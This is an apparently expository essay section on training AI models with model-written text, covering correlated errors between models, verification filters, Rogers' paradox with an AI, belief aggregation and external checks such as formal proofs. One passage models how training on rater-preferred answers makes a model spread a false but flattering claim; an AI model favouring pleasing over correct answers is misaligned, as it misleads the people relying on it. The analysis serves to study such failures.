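We can measure how strongly two models' agreement supports a claim by testing them on claims whose truth we already know. Suppose each model accepts 90% of true claims and 20% of false ones. One model's acceptance then multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the models erred independently, acceptance by both would multiply the odds by about 20.

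Now suppose we test the two models on 200 true and 200 false claims, and they both accept 171 of the true ones and 24 of the false ones. When both accept a claim, the odds that it is true rise by a factor of (171/200) / (24/200), or 7.1. If the claim was equally likely to be true or false beforehand, its probability of being true is now 88%, compared with 82% after one model accepts it and 95% if the two models had been independent. The second model's acceptance multiplies the odds by only 1.6, which is the extra contribution of a second believer in Goldman's formula.

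These figures apply only to claims like those in the test. Two models might make unrelated mistakes in arithmetic but share every common misconception about diet. A method that Gorbett and colleagues developed to spot false agreement worked fairly well on the kinds of claims it was trained on, but much less well on new datasets. The models may also have seen the test answers during training. In Douven's study, the most advanced models appeared to be 35.8% better than the small ones, but their lead shrank to 8.9% on questions that were settled after all the models' training data ended.

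Some shared errors can be detected even when nobody knows the answers. Gorbett and colleagues gave models pairs of opposite claims, such as "61 is smaller than 72" and "61 is larger than 72." If two models both accept both claims, they must share at least one error. Counting these cases gives a minimum rate of false agreement, but it misses errors when the models' answers don't contradict each other. For example, it would not count two models that wrongly accept "Sydney is the capital of Australia" and reject "Sydney is not the capital of Australia."

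## Can checks and fresh observation keep the feedback loop accurate?

Checking model-written text before it becomes training data can keep the text accurate, as long as the check accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. A check that makes the same mistakes as the models can make those mistakes more common. In simulations, an AI that pools what people already know leaves them better informed in the long run only if people test its answers or it also learns directly from the world.

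### Typical text and text that meets a standard

Drift removes rare claims even when nobody selects which text to publish. Riis also studied what happens when people or software do select, and distinguished two ways they can do it. In descriptive publishing, writers add text that is typical of what already exists. In normative publishing, they favour text that meets some standard, such as a program that passes its tests or a proof whose steps are valid.

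Riis proved that descriptive publishing drives text towards patterns that a model with a short memory could have produced. For example, suppose a text repeats 0011 forever. A model that uses only the previous symbol learns that 0 and 1 are always equally likely to come next, so it writes 0s and 1s at random. Each pair of adjacent symbols keeps its original frequency, but the repeating pattern disappears. A model that used the previous two symbols would have continued the pattern.

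Riis measured the structure that a short-memory model misses by calculating how many extra bits it would take to encode the text using that model's predictions. In this example, it takes one extra bit per block of three symbols. Descriptive publishing shrinks this excess to zero, while a standard that favours the pattern can preserve it.

Two simulations with five symbols compared the two rules. In each of 40 generations, new text replaced all the old text. A short-memory model wrote 20% of the new text, and writers who worked with blocks of five symbols wrote the rest. The gap fell almost to zero when these writers recycled blocks from the current text, but it settled at 2.57 bits, a little over half the maximum, when they kept publishing from a fixed set of 30 blocks.

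This result is unsurprising, because 80% of the new text came from the same outside source in every generation. That source was also random, so it had structure but no truth. An elaborate hoax can have as much structure as an accurate history. In Riis's model, truth makes a difference only if true text is more likely to meet the standard for publishing.

Selection also changes what later models learn. An answer's share of the published text is proportional to its original probability multiplied by its chance of acceptance. Suppose 40% of a model's answers are correct, and a check accepts 90% of the correct answers and 20% of the wrong ones. Correct answers then make up 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12), or 75%, of the accepted answers. The next model can learn this proportion from the text without repeating the check, but it doesn't see the failed attempts, which might have taught it how to find a proof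 or fix a program.

### How good does a check have to be?

Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, worked out the answer for a simple model that sorts examples into two categories and has unlimited training data. Let *p* be the share of wrong answers in its data before checking, and suppose that the check keeps a share *φ* of the correct answers and a share *ψ* of the wrong ones. The trained model becomes perfectly accurate if

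p < 1 / (1 + ψ/φ)

and always wrong if *p* is above this threshold. The condition means that more correct answers than wrong ones must survive the check. The sudden switch resembles Condorcet's theorem with an unlimited number of votes.

Here are four possible checks on answers that are 40% correct:

| Correct answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct share afterwards | Highest error rate the check can handle |
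|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 20% | 75% | 82% |
| 90% | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 40% | 50% |
| 20% | 90% | 13% | 18% |

A check that shares a model's errors will look like one of the last two rows. It could match the first row on most questions and the last row on a popular misconception, so its overall accuracy can hide the problem.

Even a weak check can make a large difference over several generations. In the invented example of a corpus stuck at 25% correct, people wrote 30% of the new text and were right 60% of the time, while models with a conformity strength of 2 wrote the rest. Suppose developers apply the check in the second row to the models' text and generate enough extra text to replace what the check rejects. The correct share of the corpus rises to 28% after one generation, 51% after six and eventually 87%. If the check instead accepts 60% of correct answers and 90% of wrong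 ones, the correct share falls to 21%.

Feng and colleagues tested real checks on a small model trained on 200,000 examples to calculate eigenvalues, a set of numbers that describe a matrix. Its answers were within 1% of the correct values 20% of the time. With 50 candidate answers per problem, at least one was that accurate 60% of the time. But the candidate the model rated most probable was that accurate only 19% of the time, so the model could produce good answers without being able to identify them.

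New models trained on unchecked answers did worse than the original, even with 10 million examples. With a perfect check, the new model was nearly twice as accurate as the original, and much weaker checks also helped. With 10 million examples, the new model beat the original even when the check let through just over half of the wrong answers. If 20% of the answers were right to begin with, about two-thirds of those that passed were still wrong. The new model could probably improve anyway because wrong eigenvalues differ from one another, unlike a misconception that everyone states the same way.

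A more capable model isn't always a better checker. In another experiment, Llama 2 7B summarized news articles, and researchers compared ways to choose which summaries to train on. Llama 3 was better at writing summaries, but selecting those to which it assigned the highest probability worked about as well as choosing at random. Selecting with Llama 2 itself worked better. Feng and colleagues suggest that this selected examples that were easy to learn from. The pool also included many articles that Llama 2 had not trained on, so the better result doesn't show that Llama 2 could detect its own mistakes.

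The best method scored each of Llama 2's summaries by comparing it with a human-written one. Training on the top-scoring 12.5% worked better than training on human summaries of all the articles.

### Where repeated checking leads

A check can improve a model for a few rounds and then make it worse. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies a model that estimates unknown quantities, generates data from its estimates, and retrains on the data that a verifier accepts. The verifier accepts or rejects data based on its own estimate of those quantities. The paper proves that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model's estimates move towards the verifier's, even when the verifier's are wrong.

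For example, suppose the true value is 10, the model starts at 8 and the verifier's estimate is 11. If each round halves the distance between the model and the verifier, the model's estimates are 9.5, 10.25, 10.63 and 10.81. The error falls from 2 to 0.25 in two rounds, then rises towards 1, so developers who stopped measuring after two rounds would see only the improvement. With a stricter verifier, the estimates would still converge to 11, but faster.

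In an experiment with images, the researchers trained a generator on 500 handwritten digits, then repeatedly retrained it on its own output. Without a verifier, the images deteriorated badly. When a verifier trained on 60,000 real images selected the best 10% of the output for each retraining, the generator scored 21.2 after 40 rounds on a measure of image quality where lower is better. A generator trained directly on all 60,000 images scored 17.6. The verifier had supplied information that the generator lacked. Verifiers trained on fewer real images produced smaller gains, which stopped early or reversed.

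The theory assumes there is one correct set of values to estimate, which fits measurement better than good writing. It also leaves out new human text, which could pull the model back towards the truth. But it suggests that using one model to filter every generation of training data is risky, because the filter's mistakes would push in the same direction each time, while random mistakes would tend to cancel out.

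### Selecting what people like

Human approval is another kind of filter. Yi and colleagues describe a 2024 theoretical study by Ferbach and colleagues in which repeatedly training a model on the outputs people prefer leads it to produce only the highest-rated ones. This is useful if raters can recognize the correct answer, but they may also prefer an answer because it is reassuring, flattering or familiar.

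Suppose 10% of a model's answers make a false but pleasing claim and the rest are correct. In each round, people compare two randomly chosen answers. If one is false and the other correct, they pick the false one 60% of the time. The next model then gives false and correct answers in the same proportions as the answers people picked. The false claim appears in 43% of answers after ten rounds and 85% after twenty.

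Conformist copying would have eliminated such a rare claim, but a steady preference for its content can make it the majority. A rare truth could also spread through preference, and just as quickly, if only 10% of answers were correct at first and raters picked the correct answer 60% of the time. The 60% is invented, and the real figure will depend on the question and on whether raters look up the answer.

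### Adding an AI to Rogers' model

Rogers' paradox is that copying that takes little effort can spread through a population without making it more successful on average. *Revisiting Rogers' Paradox in the Context of Human-AI Interaction* (Collins, Bhatt and Sucholutsky, 2025) adds to this setting an AI that learns from everyone at once.

The simulation has 1,000 people in a world where one behaviour works best. At each step, the world has a 1% chance of changing, which makes everyone's behaviour outdated. People who learn for themselves find the best behaviour 66% of the time, or 62.7% after a penalty for trying. Copying another person or the AI carries no penalty. People with the right behaviour have a 93% chance of surviving each step, compared with 85% for the others, and newcomers usually inherit a survivor's way of learning.

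After each step, the AI adopts the population's average. If 58% of people have the right behaviour, the AI passes it on 58% of the time. The simulation ran for 200,000 steps, and over the last 50,000 an average of 58% of people had the right behaviour, the same as when everyone learned individually. When the AI gives good answers, more people copy it and fewer observe the world, so its answers get worse until copying has no advantage. Making the AI easier or more reliable to copy than another person did not change this.

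One obvious remedy is to make the AI unavailable whenever people would do better on their own. In the simulations, this greatly reduced reliance on the AI but left the long-run level unchanged. What did raise it was Enquist and colleagues' strategy of copying first and learning individually if the result fails. If the AI is right 58% of the time, someone who uses this strategy succeeds with a probability of

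1 − (1 − 0.58) × (1 − 0.627)

or 84%. The AI then learns from a better-informed population, which improves its answers too. The strategy worked less well in a rapidly changing world, and it assumes that people can tell when an answer has failed.

Among people who checked the AI's answers, infrequent AI updates lowered the long-run level, especially when the world changed quickly. Beyond a certain point, more frequent updates made little difference.

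In another version, the AI could observe the world directly. The population became much better informed when the AI could do this easily and usually reached the right conclusion. If it observed often but was usually wrong, people became worse informed unless they checked its answers.

Collins and colleagues also considered that using an AI might weaken people's ability to learn for themselves. Each time someone learned from the AI, their chance of success when learning on their own fell by a tenth, so seven uses would take it from 62.7% to 30%. Even when people checked the AI's answers, the population did worse than it would have without this effect. If people could also learn from each other, which was more demanding but didn't weaken their skills, they came to prefer that and the population stayed well informed. Phasing out the AI also allowed a population to recover.

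*AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) describes a related danger, which Stone Center's *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026) explains using the example of investing. An investor needs to understand both their own circumstances and how stocks and bonds work. People usually learn the two together, which adds to the general knowledge available to others. If an AI gives them good personal advice, they may stop learning. In the model, general knowledge can eventually disappear if the AI is accurate enough and people readily cut back their own effort. Better ways of sharing human knowledge make this less likely.

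*The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) objects that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge, and that nobody has measured how much people would reduce their effort. The assumption looks weak now that AI systems prove new theorems. The paper also cites a 25% fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a question-and-answer site for programmers. That is evidence that people share less there, but they may still be learning.

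### When an AI averages everyone's beliefs

A population can also make poor use of evidence it already has. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models people who each make one noisy observation of some quantity and get no further evidence. Each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with an average of their contacts' estimates, until everyone agrees. The best possible result is the simple average of all the original observations.

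People may miss this result if they talk mostly to their own group. Suppose a majority group is twice as large as a minority, and two people are ten times as likely to be connected if they belong to the same group. The majority makes 67% of the observations, but those observations have 78% of the influence on the final estimate.

Now add an AI that forms a weighted average of people's estimates and reports it back to them. At each step, half of its output comes from their current estimates and half from its own previous output. If everyone gives the AI's output a weight of 30%, the paper's formula produces these results:

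| Majority's weight in the AI's training | Majority's influence on the final estimate |
|---|---|
| No AI | 78% |
| 50% | 58% |
| 67% | 70% |
| 90% | 86% |

The AI helps most here when its training weights match the sizes of the groups. If the majority has more than 80% of the weight, the AI always makes the final estimate worse, and the harm grows as the groups become more separate. Giving the minority more than half of the weight can help when the groups are moderately separate, but it overcorrects when they mix freely and also fails when they hardly mix.

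Developers don't know exactly how separate the groups are or how much each relies on the AI. Acemoglu and colleagues therefore looked for training weights that would improve the result across a wide range of cases. Such weights exist if the AI updates slowly enough, but there are practically none if it updates too quickly, because it then learns from estimates that it and the majority have already shaped.

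Collins and colleagues found that slow updates can do harm, but in a different setting. In their model, the world keeps changing, so an AI that rarely updates gives outdated answers. In the averaging model, the quantity never changes and no evidence arrives, so slow updating doesn't cause this problem. A real AI might need to take in new observations quickly but learn more slowly from opinions that its own answers have influenced.

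Specialized AIs do better than a single general AI in the averaging model. Suppose each group has first-hand evidence about one of two topics, such as local health services and local industry. Separate AIs, each trained on the group that knows its topic and trusted most by that group, improve the estimates for both topics. Replacing them with one AI that uses the same weights for everything makes at least one estimate worse. But the model assumes that people without evidence start with an estimate of zero, so including them always pulls the average away from the truth. Real people may have no opinion, or may have useful evidence that developers overlook.

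*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports more elaborate simulations in which people and an AI learn from each other. In one, the group settled on a wrong belief and grew increasingly confident in it. In another, people who had strongly agreed that a shrinking workforce harms innovation ended up arguing that well-managed population decline is good for future generations. Either view might be right, so the second result shows that opinions shifted, but not that they became less accurate.

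### Answers that the majority never gave

A model can go beyond what people wrote if it can test its answers against something other than people's opinions. Collins and colleagues compare this to individual learning. Their examples include compiling code, playing games against itself and acting in the physical world. They also mention searching the web, but that is often another form of copying. It counts as observation only if it leads to something like a new measurement.

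Training on majority answers reinforces whatever answer a model already gives most often, but an outside check lets developers reinforce a rare one. Suppose a model solves a problem in 1% of its attempts and the check never makes mistakes. The chance of at least one correct solution is 63% after 100 attempts and over 99% after 500. Developers can then train the model on the solutions that passed.

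When correct solutions are this rare, the check must be very reliable. If it accepted every correct solution and 1% of wrong ones, about half of the accepted solutions would be wrong. Software tests can accept wrong solutions, since a program may pass every test and still fail on an input that nobody tried.

Mathematical proofs allow much stricter checks. In November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about how prime numbers are distributed. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) reports that Alpöge found it with the company's AI, Claude. The proof is written in 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified it as correct the next day, after several independent checks, as they describe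 in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026).

Counting could not have found this proof in a corpus, because nobody had written it. Its acceptance also did not depend on how many mathematicians already believed the hypothesis. People still have to check that the formal statement means what mathematicians intend, because a computer can't confirm that, but reading the statement is much easier than checking millions of lines by hand.

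### What could serve as a check in history, medicine or politics?

Historians can't rerun the past, but they can look for evidence that existed before a claim became popular. For the story of Alan MacMasters and the electric toaster, that evidence could have been a patent or a newspaper from the 1890s. Newly discovered letters or archaeological remains can also provide fresh observations. Missing records are harder to interpret, since many real events left no records.

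Medical researchers can compare people who receive a treatment with similar people who don't, ideally assigning them at random. A good trial can overturn a belief that almost every document repeats. But a model is usually trained on a report of the trial, which may contain errors or leave out unfavourable results. Several trials by separate teams are more useful than several articles about one trial.

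Some checks also come too late to help. A possible cause of cancer may take decades to study, so developers could retrain a model many times before new evidence arrives, and each version could repeat the same claim.

Some claims in political text are easier to check than others. Election officials can count votes, and statisticians can measure unemployment, although people may dispute their methods. Researchers can compare a forecast about a tax's effects with what happens later, but they can't observe what would have happened without the tax. Forecasts with a clear outcome and date are easier to score, and a model's record on them gives some evidence about how far to trust its next forecast.

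Whether a tax is fair depends partly on values, so no experiment can settle it. Riis warns that filters for open-ended writing may reinforce existing social or editorial preferences. Developers could instead ask supporters of each position whether a model has described their view accurately. Their answers would be a good check on the description, but not on whether the view is right.
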